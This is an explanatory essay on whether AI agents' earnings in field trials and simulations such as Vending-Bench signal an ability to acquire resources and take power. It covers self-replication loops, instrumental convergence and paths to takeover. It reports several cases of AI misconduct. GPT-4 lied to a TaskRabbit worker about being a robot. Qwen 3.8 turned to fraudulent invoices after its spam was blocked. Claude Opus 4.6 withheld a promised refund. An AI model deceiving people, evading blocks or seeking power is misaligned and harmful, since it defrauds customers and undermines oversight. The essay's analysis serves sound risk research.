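# What AI agents' real-world earnings show about their ability to acquire resources and take power

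## What economic agency means and why it is used as a warning sign

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a bank account. Since 2023, companies, researchers and hobbyists have given agents real money and told them to make more of it. Agents now run shops, sell services and trade cryptocurrency. People who worry about AI taking power from humans follow the results, because a system that can raise money on its own might also be able to get whatever else it needed to act against human wishes.

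In mid-October 2024, a cryptocurrency wallet in the name of Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on the social network X, held about $656,000, according to Arkham's *Terminal Of Truths* (2024). Its value reached millions of dollars before the year ended. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), a trial that finished in December 2026, had leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run fifteen small businesses with real bank accounts. These models were far stronger than Truth Terminal, but all fifteen businesses lost money. It is unclear what either result shows about danger. The dollar amounts can't measure it directly, because that would mean AI became safer between 2024 and 2026, which almost nobody in the field believes.

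The danger is a takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive power over people against their will. No one can test for this directly, because a successful test would itself be a takeover, so researchers look for a measurable proxy. An obvious candidate is resource acquisition, which means gaining money, computing power, labour or anything else that can serve many goals. Many theorists expect an agent with almost any ambitious goal to have a reason to want such resources. Money is the easiest of them to count, and it buys most of the others.

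Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave roughly this reason for letting Claude run a small office shop in 2025. Anthropic's *Project Vend* calls the shop a "good preliminary test of AI's ability to manage and acquire economic resources" and raises two worries about an agent that passes. Criminals could use it to finance their activities, and in the longer term, more autonomous AI systems may themselves have reason to acquire resources without human oversight. A criminal could use an agent that earns well and hands all the money to its owner, but an AI takeover would need an agent that keeps the money or at least decides where it goes.

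Results can also differ greatly depending on where a test takes place. A sandbox is a closed test environment in which an agent's actions have no outside effect. A simulation is a sandbox in which software produces the customers, suppliers and money. In a field trial, the money and customers are real, and an operator (the person or company that deploys the agent and can stop it) sets up the trial and watches it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished a simulated year of running a vending machine with about $15,500 on average in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, but a later version of the same model opened five real businesses for MMM-Bench and sold nothing. The gap does not prove the simulation wrong, because a simulated year and a few days of real trading are different tasks. But it leaves open whether real-world earnings are a better proxy for takeover ability than a demonstration in a sandbox.

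### Earning, holding and spending

Economic agency is the ability to earn, hold and spend money through one's own decisions. People often speak of it as one thing, but real cases pull the three parts apart:

- Earning: in MMM-Bench a Claude model's business printing same-day funeral programmes made two sales to strangers (and still finished $503 down).
- Holding: Truth Terminal's wallet kept cryptocurrency that strangers had sent to it, although the chatbot had sold them nothing.
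- Spending: the seven agents in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) spent $360 on real-world transactions and took in no revenue at all.

Spending is the easiest to arrange because an operator only has to give the agent a payment card. Earning is harder because someone else has to pay the agent, and in an honest business that person has to want what it sells. Holding money depends less on skill than on custody, which means practical control over the money, such as having the keys to a wallet or the login to an account. Banks verify their customers' identities, and software has no identity to verify. Arkham argued in 2024 that cryptocurrency lets an AI agent avoid these checks.

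Control over money matters more for takeover than the ability to earn it, but most trials measure earnings, which don't show on their own whether an agent has that control. An agent with sole control of a fortune that somebody gave it could start hiring people tomorrow, even if it has never sold anything. If the operator keeps the login, an agent has no money of its own to misuse, however well it sells.

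### Six questions to put to any case with real money

Truth Terminal set off an argument of this kind within days. A widely shared account described it as an AI model manipulating people into giving it resources, which is the first step in some doom scenarios. The October 2024 essay *So this went viral yesterday* quoted that account and replied that this was a story about crypto. Both sides agreed that the money was there but disagreed about how it had got there and who was responsible. Asking a few plain questions reveals most of that disagreement.

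1. Who supplied the starting capital? The investor Marc Andreessen sent Truth Terminal $50,000 in bitcoin in July 2024, months before its wallet made the news. Growth from a gift says less about an agent than growth from its own sales.

2. Who had the idea? Accounts of the same event can differ here. Arkham described Truth Terminal as fixated on launching a token. In Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* it was crypto traders who launched the token, coaxed a wallet address out of the chatbot and gave it nearly two million units. The token was a memecoin, a cryptocurrency whose price rests on attention and jokes, with no business behind it.

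3. Who carried out the work? In Anthropic's office shop, staff of Andon Labs restocked the fridge. They also played the wholesaler, which nobody told the model.

4. Who has custody? A wallet or an account may carry an agent's name while a human holds the keys. Truth Terminal needed human intermediaries to set up its wallet, so its name on the wallet settles little.

5. Who can stop the agent? The operator usually can, and so can the companies whose services the agent uses. When Qwen 3.8, one of the models in the Bottleneck Labs trial, sent too many unwanted emails, the email providers blocked them. It then turned to the payment company Stripe and invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 of work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices and shut the accounts.

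6. Who pays for the computing? Inference cost, the price of the computing needed to run a model, can dwarf everything else. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents used about $2,800 of it in 72 hours. They had $300 each, or $2,100 between them, and no income, so they could not have paid that bill themselves. Each would have needed to clear about $130 a day just to keep running. The published losses in MMM-Bench leave computing out altogether, as Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, pointed out.

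A case comes closer to what people fear when the answer to more of these questions is "the agent." If every answer is a human, a large balance is mainly evidence about those humans. For takeover risk, who holds the funds and who can stop the agent probably matter more than who had the idea, because an agent can copy an idea from anyone, while an operator who holds the keys can quickly end the venture.

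### The 2023 tests of GPT-4

Early tests of whether AI models were dangerous included checking whether they could make money. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave several versions of the model to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, to test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), ARC wrapped the model in a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate to copies of itself. ARC ran the program on a rented cloud server, gave it a little money and paid access to a language model, and tested whether it could earn more money, start more copies and make itself harder to disable.

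Those abilities belong together because they can form a loop. An agent with money can rent a server, run a copy of its model there, and use what the copy earns to rent another server. The loop continues only if each copy is self-funding, meaning that it earns enough to pay all of its own running costs, including computing. A copy that falls slightly short uses up its capital and stops, but one with even a small surplus can multiply without further help from anybody, at least until someone notices and cuts it off.

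ARC found the versions of GPT-4 it tested "ineffective" at replicating, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. This result is weaker than it sounds because ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) and did not test the version OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and solved problems better. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require both fine-tuning and testing the released version.

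Most people remember these tests for a single exchange. To get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, GPT-4 wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

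News reports described GPT-4 as hiring a human on its own initiative. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) draws on ARC's fuller account to show that the model had much more human help. The researchers supplied the budget and the TaskRabbit login, and suggested hiring a worker. Because GPT-4 could not browse the web, a researcher clicked the links and typed the text, and also nudged the model's reasoning when it stalled. GPT-4 did come up with the lie it told the worker. The episode is therefore decent evidence that a 2023 model could deceive a stranger in a short conversation, but almost no evidence that it could acquire anything, because researchers supplied the capital, the idea and the labour, and kept custody of the account. The paper calls the setting a tightly constrained sandbox, although the worker was a real person who was deceived.

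ARC's evaluation team, which later became the independent organisation METR, turned the approach into a research programme. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) tested for what they called "autonomous replication and adaptation", the ability to acquire resources, make copies of oneself and cope with new obstacles in the real world. They built four agents and gave them twelve tasks, but the agents completed only the easiest. They warned that such tests could not rule out the ability in the next generation of models.

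OpenAI ran its own version on a later model. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported a score of 0% across 100 trials, although the model finished some of the steps. The listed tasks included loading an open-source language model on a cloud account and building a proxy for OpenAI's programming interface, which is software engineering "in service of fraud". An escaped model might well need to do both. None of the listed tasks required the model to find a customer, so "resource acquisition" had come to mean mostly the technical half of the loop, and a model could have got a perfect score without earning any money. These results are too old to show what the models of 2026 can do.

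### Suleyman's million-dollar test

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now leads AI at Microsoft, proposed a test focused on earning in his then-forthcoming book *The Coming Wave*, as Fortune (2023) reported that June. He suggested giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could turn the money into $1 million by inventing a product, writing a business plan, finding manufacturers and listing the item for sale. He called this a modern Turing test, after Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether its conversation could pass for a person's.

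Hackaday (2023), a website for engineers, objected that most humans would fail the test of turning $100,000 into $1 million, and that a spreadsheet that studied the performance of mutual funds might pass, given enough time. At 7% a year, that would take about 34 years. But *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (Suleyman, 2023) required the AI to make the million on a retail web platform "in a few months", which is too soon for an index fund. The objection about humans is harder to answer. Very few people could meet that deadline either, so failing the test would be little evidence of whether an AI was capable in other ways.

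Suleyman said he was testing what an AI could get done in the world, not its intelligence, and he thought one might pass in as little as two years. He treated a pass as a warning that AI had entered a new phase, and he thought there should be a public conversation, and probably a pause, before anyone released such a system. He argued that a system that passed could also help win elections, run infrastructure and take enemy territory, but he gave little support for this large step beyond saying that the skills involved are general. Designing a product and haggling with a factory require planning, persuasion and persistence, but they do not require secrecy or the ability to overcome people who are trying to stop the system.

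His test also leaves some control with humans, who still approve various steps, open the bank account and sign the contracts. The AI would have the idea and do nearly all the work, but a person would hold the account and could stop the AI. The Australian Computer Society (ACS) compared the proposal with HustleGPT, a March 2023 experiment in which a writer gave GPT-4 a budget of $100. The writer acted on the model's instructions, so he did most of the work himself.

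In January 2026, Suleyman was still asking whether an agent could take $100,000 and "legally" turn it into $1 million (Agarwal, 2026, *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*). Adding "legally" makes sense for a test of useful business skill, since it would disqualify an agent that bills strangers for work it never did. But an AI system trying to gain power against people's will would have no reason to stay within the law, so a test that counts only lawful income could miss most of what such a system was able to take.

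## The argument from earning money to taking power

Suleyman went from a million dollars to winning elections and taking territory in a single step. Other writers have filled in more of the reasoning, starting with what an AI system would want. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that even a system with a harmless goal could do harm unless its designers took care to prevent it. He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to have "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These included drives to protect themselves and to acquire resources.

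An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps with something else. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a few such goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He called this idea instrumental convergence and discussed five of these goals: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

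This applies even to an agent that isn't greedy. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" for that reason, and pointed out that most people have good instrumental reasons to fill in a tax return but nobody has a drive to do it. He also imagined an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32, and then to check again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if the agent gives up nothing to get resources and has no better use for them, it never has a reason to stop.

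Acquiring resources usually takes effort, and Bostrom acknowledged that the effort may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to acquire them or that competes with others of similar power. Both conditions fit the agents of 2026 fairly well. An agent that sells websites, for example, competes with everyone else who can rent the same model.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom went further and argued that instrumental convergence gives us reason to expect an existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) as the default outcome of creating a superintelligent machine. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test this argument on an agent with randomly selected desires. He concluded that we should not think the agent more likely than not to make choices that gain it resources. A critic replied that Gallow's models leave out the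 kind of action Bostrom had in mind, which puts an agent in a better position to pursue its goals later. If the critic is right, Gallow's result does little to weaken the argument about money, because an agent that earns money can spend it on its goals later.

### Carlsmith's account of power-seeking AI

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the worry into six claims about the period up to 2070, each of which assumes the ones before it:

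1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand what power over people would do for those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy.
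4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Some of this will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith put the chance of all six premises being true at about 5%, then raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. Both estimates predate the agents that now run shops.

Carlsmith argued that whether people seek power depends on how hard it is to get. He was answering the objection that most people don't seek power, so intelligent planners in general may not either. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. If he is right, an agent's skill at earning could affect what it tries to do as well as what it can do, because earning money makes sense as a step in many more plans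 when it is easy.

Business trials measure only an agent's skill at making money. The operator tells the agent to make money, so a profit can't show that the agent would have sought money for reasons of its own. Carlsmith's example of unprompted acquisition comes from a simulation in which OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek. OpenAI rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, and gave no direct reward for handling the blocks and ramps. Both teams learned to take control of them anyway. This is better evidence for instrumental convergence than profits in a business trial, although the simulated world was very simple and, as Carlsmith noted, nobody was trying to discourage the behaviour.

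### From a first sale to power that nobody can reverse

Suppose an agent did want power and tried to get it through business, against its operator's wishes. It would have to do five things:

1. Earn money.
2. Keep the money when someone objects.
3. Turn the money into computing power and labour.
4. Grow by reinvesting the proceeds.
5. Convert its wealth into power that others can't reverse.

Running a shop at a profit is a fair test of whether an agent can earn money, provided the agent did the work. But selling is only one way to get money. Carlsmith also listed stealing, investing and gaining influence over wealthy people. Theft may well be faster than selling for an agent that can break into computers.

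An ordinary shop trial hardly tests whether an agent can keep money, because nobody objects to the agent having it. The operator wants a profit and can usually empty the account at any time. Carlsmith's example of an easy correction is a laboratory that notices an AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. A much harder case is a system that has hacked into and copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world. A test of where an agent falls between these cases would need people to try to recover money while the agent tried to stop them, perhaps by hiding behind a shell company or impersonating a human.

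An agent that pays a supplier or hires a contractor has turned money into labour, so a shop does test part of the third link. Money is harder to turn into computing power. Developers of the leading models keep the weights, the files of numbers that make up a model, on their own servers, and customers pay to send requests. An agent that runs on such a service can buy more requests until the developer refuses to sell them. It can't rent a server and start an independent copy of itself unless it steals the weights. Without them, it could only run a model whose weights anyone can download.

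To grow, an agent needs somewhere to reinvest its profits. A vending machine that earns 10% a month on $1,000 of stock won't earn 10% on $1 million of stock, because the office it serves has only so many people. To keep growing, the agent would have to repeatedly open new, larger businesses.

None of the shops run by AI agents tests the last step of the argument, which is taking power. Carlsmith lists possible ways to do this, including lobbying, backing political candidates, controlling automated factories and threatening people with weapons. To be irreversible, an AI system's power would have to survive determined attempts by governments to take it back. The system would also need electricity and chips, so it would have to run the power stations and factories itself or make sure that people kept running them.

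Proof that an agent can earn money establishes only the first of the argument's five links. As an illustration with invented numbers, if each link had a 50% chance of holding when the earlier ones hold, all five would hold about 3% of the time, and proving the first would raise this only to about 6%. The real increase would probably be larger, because planning and persuasion help with every link. An agent that is very good at earning is therefore likely to be better than average at the rest, though we can't tell how much better from its earnings alone.

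### What it takes to grow without help

An agent is self-funding over any period in which:

revenue − goods − fees − advertising − inference cost ≥ 0

An agent whose income exactly covers its costs can keep running but can't grow. A hypothetical shop run by an agent has sales of $3,000 a month and spends $1,800 on goods, $150 on fees and $300 on advertising, which leaves $750 to cover inference. If inference costs $900, the shop loses $150 a month and eventually closes. If inference costs $600, the shop makes $150 a month, which is 1.5% of its starting capital of $10,000. If its capital kept growing by 1.5% a month, the agent would need about 64 years to reach $1 billion.

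If the price of computing halves, inference costs $300 and the shop clears $450 a month. The wait for $1 billion then falls to about 22 years, although the agent is no better at business. Cheaper computing can therefore make an agent self-funding, and a trial that leaves out inference costs can't show whether an agent is self-funding.

If an agent reinvests everything and grows at a steady monthly rate g, the number of months it needs is:

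ln(target ÷ starting capital) ÷ ln(1 + g)

To turn $10,000 into $1 billion, an agent has to multiply its money by 100,000. This takes about 121 months, or ten years, if the money grows 10% a month, and about 28 months if it grows 50% a month. Suleyman's test requires a tenfold increase in "a few months". If that means six months, the agent's money has to grow by about 47% a month, which is close to the 50% rate.

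With compound growth, most of the money comes near the end. At 50% a month, the agent has about $33 million after 20 months and makes the remaining 97% of its $1 billion in the last eight months or so. For much of the time, its balance would be no larger than an ordinary small company's, so the balance would give little warning.

Speed also affects whether the agent reaches its target. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month (another invented figure) that a bank, the operator or the police stop it. An agent growing at 50% a month has about a 24% chance of lasting the 28 months it needs. At 10% a month, it needs 121 months, and its chance of lasting that long is about one in 500. This calculation assumes that the growth rate never falls, which overstates the agent's chances because good investments run out. Still, it suggests that a small, steady profit is much less worrying than a large return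 that an agent can repeat.

### How far a result should change an estimate

Earnings can overstate or understate an AI system's ability to take over. A system without that ability may make money because it was lucky, because people gave it some, or because humans did the difficult parts. Another may be very good at breaking into computers, and able to take over, but lose money because it is bad at setting prices. It might also hide what it can do.

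A worked example shows what this does to the evidence. All the figures are invented. Suppose that 5% of systems are capable of a takeover, that a capable system passes an earnings test 90% of the time, and that an incapable one passes 30% of the time. Out of 1,000 systems, the results would be:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable of takeover | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Not capable | 285 | 665 | 950 |
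| Total | 330 | 670 | 1,000 |

Of the 330 systems that pass, 45 are capable of a takeover, so a pass raises the estimated chance that a system is capable from 5% to about 14%. Of the 670 that fail, 5 are capable, so a failure lowers the chance to about 0.7%. A pass is a reason to look more closely, but the system is still probably incapable of a takeover. A failure gives more reassurance that a system is incapable, at least on these numbers.

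The reassurance depends almost entirely on the assumption that a capable system would pass 90% of the time. Suppose instead that it would pass only 40% of the time, because running a shop has little to do with what makes a system dangerous. A pass then raises the estimate from 5% to about 7%, and a failure lowers it to about 4%, so the test is nearly useless. Nobody knows the true pass rate, because no system is known to be capable of a takeover.

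Researchers have more influence over the 30% pass rate among incapable systems. They could require the agent to find its own customers, pay for its own computing and keep the money while someone tried to recover it. If only 3% of incapable systems passed this harder test, and capable ones still passed 90% of the time, a pass would raise the estimate to about 61%. The same calculation applies to a sandboxed test, so using real money improves a test only if it better separates capable systems from incapable ones. Real customers could expose an agent that had only learned to exploit a simulation. But agents can also profit by luck in real markets, which would let more incapable systems pass.

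### Income that others can cut off

An agent that earns money lawfully depends on people who can take that money or stop it from earning more. A bank can freeze its account, a court can order it to pay the money back, and the developer can stop serving the model. If the law treats the operator as the owner of the money, the operator can ask for it. An agent that holds cryptocurrency doesn't need a bank, but it still has to rent servers from companies that can switch them off. Its lawful wealth would therefore depend on the same institutions it would have to defeat to take power.

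Income may also give an AI system a reason to avoid conflict. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, proposed that the likelihood of AI aggression depends mainly on how much a system expects to gain from cooperation compared with conflict. A system that might lose a conflict has less reason to start one, especially if it would also lose a good lawful income.

This protects people only while an agent gains more by cooperating. Bostrom warned that an agent that behaves well for instrumental reasons would change its behaviour at once if it expected to do better without humans. Carlsmith added that an agent with long-term goals might behave well long after deployment, because openly seeking power was not yet worth the risk. A harmless agent and a patient dangerous one would both trade honestly for years, so a record of honest trading would do little to tell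 them apart.

### Takeovers that start without any income

A dangerous AI system might never need to sell anything. A system inside an AI company would already be running on some of the best computers in the world, close to its own weights and to staff who use it every day. If it could copy those weights out of the company or take over the computers, it would have no reason to spend ten years building a business.

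Security incidents involving AI developers make this more than hypothetical. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* discusses several from 2026, including a June breach of an Australian government health portal. A breach falls far short of a takeover, but an agent that can break into other people's computers doesn't need to earn money to rent them.

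This objection makes poor earnings less reassuring, because it describes a capable system that would fail an earnings test or never take one. It weakens the case for worrying about good earnings less, because a system that had escaped from its developer would still need electricity, computers and probably human help, and money is the easiest way to get them without attracting attention.

### Wealth, capability and power

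Wealth alone is not enough for a person or company to rule the world. A billionaire can pay for a political campaign but still has to obey the courts, and a determined enough government can seize a company. Even $1 billion would not pay for a single semiconductor factory, which Carlsmith noted in 2021 costs billions.

An AI system might do more than a rich person with the same money. A rich person has to work through employees, who can refuse, resign or talk to the police. An AI system with access to its own weights could spend its money on running copies of itself, which might coordinate much better than a group of humans. Carlsmith also observed that human abilities limit companies, and human values guide them, in ways that would not apply to a fully non-human company. He did not conclude that such a system would win, and called the step from seeking power to getting and keeping it "non-trivial".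 The system would face opposition from humans, probably helped by other AI systems, and perhaps competition from rival power-seeking systems.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the discussion moves too quickly from ability to power. In their 2025 AI Snake Oil essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, they complained that worries about catastrophic risk "often conflate capabilities with power", by which they mean the ability to modify one's environment. A system's capability depends largely on its design, but its power also depends on what people give it access to, what the law allows and how well others defend themselves. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argued that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They also think people can keep control of AI systems without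 first solving the problem of giving them the right goals.

The distinction is a good one, because being a better writer would not have unblocked Qwen 3.8's emails in the Bottleneck Labs trial. But the model's switch to fake invoices illustrates that outside limits work only if someone updates them faster than agents find ways around them.

The distinction is also a reason to prefer field trials to sandboxes. A sandbox measures what a model can do when it faces only the obstacles its designers thought to include. In a field trial, the agent deals with real customers, banks and spam filters, so its earnings reflect some of its power as well as its capability. But an agent running a small, lawful shop faces only the limits that apply to such shops, and never has to deal with a police investigation.

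Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy slowly because companies have to build products, change how they work and satisfy regulators. That delay offers little protection against a hostile system. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), they pointed out that an attacker can skip that process. Against misuse they rely instead on strengthening society's defences and its ability to recover, which they call resilience. They were writing about human attackers, but an AI system that stole money would not have to wait for companies to adopt it either.

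*AI is not normal technology* (2026) objects that we cannot infer from today's slow adoption what the world will look like in fifty years. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems become able to improve themselves repeatedly.

### Losing power without a takeover

Humans could also lose power without any AI system trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people. Workers earn money because companies need them, and companies make what people want because people have money to spend. In the United States, payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. Governments also need citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers.

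If AI systems do the work more cheaply than people, each company has a reason to replace its staff, and companies that hold back lose business to those that don't. Wages then stop being people's main source of income. Companies can use their growing profits to influence laws and public opinion in favour of further replacement, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Nobody has to plan this result, since people may be acting sensibly in their own interests at every step.

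Kulveit and colleagues described two ways this could end. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps on government payments, but have less and less control over what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The researchers consider the loss of influence effectively irreversible and think that in the extreme it could plausibly lead to human extinction.

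This scenario undermines the comparison with rich people. Billionaires are kept from ruling by millions of other people who still have money, votes and work that someone needs, and gradual disempowerment would take those away. The scenario also makes trials of individual agents less informative. A thousand obedient agents that each hand their profits to a human owner would all fail a test of whether an agent can keep its money, but together they could still put many people out of work. The share of national income that goes to human workers would be a better measure than any one agent's account balance.

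The argument has weak points. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep improving without interruption while humans steadily lose power. Governments could also tax the profits and share them out, although Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would keep doing so once they no longer needed their citizens. And the pressure to replace people exists only where AI systems are cheaper or better, so the fifteen loss-making businesses in MMM-Bench put no pressure on human shopkeepers. But a company can start replacing people before an agent can run a whole business, by handing over one task at a time and leaving a human in charge of the bank account.

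## Simulated businesses

Earning money is the easiest of the five links to test, and a simulated business is the cheapest way to test it. The best-known simulation, of a vending machine, was introduced in *Vending-Bench* (2025), a paper by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs. They noted that language models had reached expert level in many subjects but still weren't doing most of society's remote work. One possible reason, which they credited to the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, was that models lacked long-term coherence, the ability to keep working sensibly at a task over a long time.

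A vending machine suits this question because every part of the job is simple. If an agent can order drinks and set a price in the first week but fails at the same tasks in the twentieth, their difficulty doesn't explain the failure. Models from early 2025 often got worse in this way during a run. Backlund and Petersson also thought success was worth watching for, because running the machine involves acquiring capital and managing resources, abilities that someone could use for harm.

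### How a simulated year works

In late 2025 Andon Labs replaced the test with Vending-Bench 2. The agent plays Charles Paxton, who runs one vending machine in San Francisco for an invented company called Vendings and Stuff. It starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It searches the internet for wholesalers and emails them to ask for prices and place orders. The goods arrive at a storage room, and the agent uses a software tool to move them into the machine. Card payments reach its account within a day, but it has to collect cash from the machine.

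The machine's location costs $2 a day. If the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row, it is bankrupt and the run ends early. Otherwise, its score is its bank balance at the end of the year, not including unsold stock. Andon Labs usually averages five runs of each model because luck can affect a single run.

Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Each product has a base level of sales, a reference price and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to the price. In an invented example, a machine sells 10 cans a day at $2, and a 10% price rise, to $2.20, cuts sales by 20%, to 8 cans. If the agent pays $1 a can, the higher price lowers its daily profit from $10 to $9.60. If it pays $1.40, the higher price raises its profit from $6 to $6.40. The agent can't see a product's base sales, reference price or elasticity, so it has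 to work out good prices from its own sales.

A full year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages, far more than the agent can see at once. According to the summary *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the limit is about 69,000 tokens (mostly words or parts of words), and the software trims older messages. An agent that doesn't write down what it agreed with a supplier in March may have no record of it by June.

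In the second version of its simulation, Andon Labs added some of the problems its agents had faced running real vending machines. Some suppliers now quote absurd prices or offer one deal and deliver a worse one, and even honest suppliers bargain hard. Deliveries can arrive late or not at all, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and unhappy customers can ask for a refund at any time. To help the agents handle these problems, Andon Labs gave them better tools for notes and reminders.

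The new suppliers affected the results immediately. Sherwood News reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro led at launch because it kept negotiating or looked elsewhere until it got a reasonable offer, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did worse, perhaps because it trusted suppliers too much. The best models still get better prices than the rest. Andon Labs found that they also keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, without the decline that the first version was built to detect.

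### The scores

Gemini 3 Pro finished its simulated year with $5,478. A year later, the leading model's balance was three times as high. GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with about $15,500, but by mid-November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken it with $16,484, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The table shows selected average final balances. A dash marks a score reported without an error range.

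| Model | Average final balance | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | $8,314 | ± $1,084 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | ± $1,367 |
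| Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 | – |

The ranges are so wide that much of the ranking is unreliable. Claude Opus 5's range, about $9,100 to $13,300, includes the averages of the next five models in the table. Gemini 4 Carbon leads GPT-6 Astra by $970, which is less than the uncertainty in GPT-6 Astra's score. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 is more reliable because their ranges don't overlap.

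Newer models don't always earn more. Claude Opus 5.5 made less than Claude Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.2, one of the most capable models on sale, came only twelfth. Across all developers, though, Andon Labs fitted a straight line through the models that set records and found a rise of $822 a month. It put the best Chinese models about 111 days behind the best Western ones. This lag matters to the takeover argument because the best models with downloadable weights are Chinese, and an escaped agent that hadn't stolen its own weights would depend on those models.

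The agents also earn far more than their computing costs. A simulated year costs $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). GPT-6 Astra ends the year with about $15,000 more than it started with, or 18 times its fees. If the sales were real, it would be self-funding. Bottleneck Labs' agents, which had to find real customers, were far from self-funding.

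### The $63,000 estimate

Andon Labs also estimated that a "good" strategy could earn $206 a day for 302 days, or roughly $63,000 in total (the multiplication gives slightly over $62,000). That leaves 63 days of the year with no earnings, presumably while the agent finds suppliers and learns what sells. Gemini 4 Carbon's profit averages about $44 a day over the year, and its final balance is about a quarter of the estimate.

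Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the $63,000 as what a strong human strategy could reach and concludes that even the top models achieve only a small fraction of skilled human performance. But the figure is a calculation, not a person's actual score. Andon Labs wrote the simulation and knows what drives its sales. A human player would have to learn that by trial and error, as the agents do, so even a good shopkeeper might earn much less than $63,000.

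The $63,000 estimate is more useful as evidence that models could still score much higher on the test. When Andon Labs published it, the company thought that models had become better at staying coherent and now fell short mainly in analysis, such as working out which products and prices would earn the most. If the leading score kept rising by $822 a month, it would take nearly five more years to reach $63,000. That forecast is weak because it extends a straight line from only about a year of results, and one model that worked out the pricing could close much of the gap at once.

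### Competition, lies and cartels

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and compete for the same customers. They can email one another (under pseudonyms in at least some games) and may trade or cooperate, but Andon Labs scores each agent separately. An agent can therefore gain from a price war or from an agreement to avoid one, and it can gain even more by breaking such an agreement.

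Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, made these games well known. Its instructions were to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance, Manthorpe (2026) reported in *Claude Opus 4.6*. In the solo test, it promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired Snickers bar, then reasoned that "every dollar matters" and never paid, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. In its review of the year, the model listed refund avoidance among its successful strategies and said it had saved hundreds of dollars.

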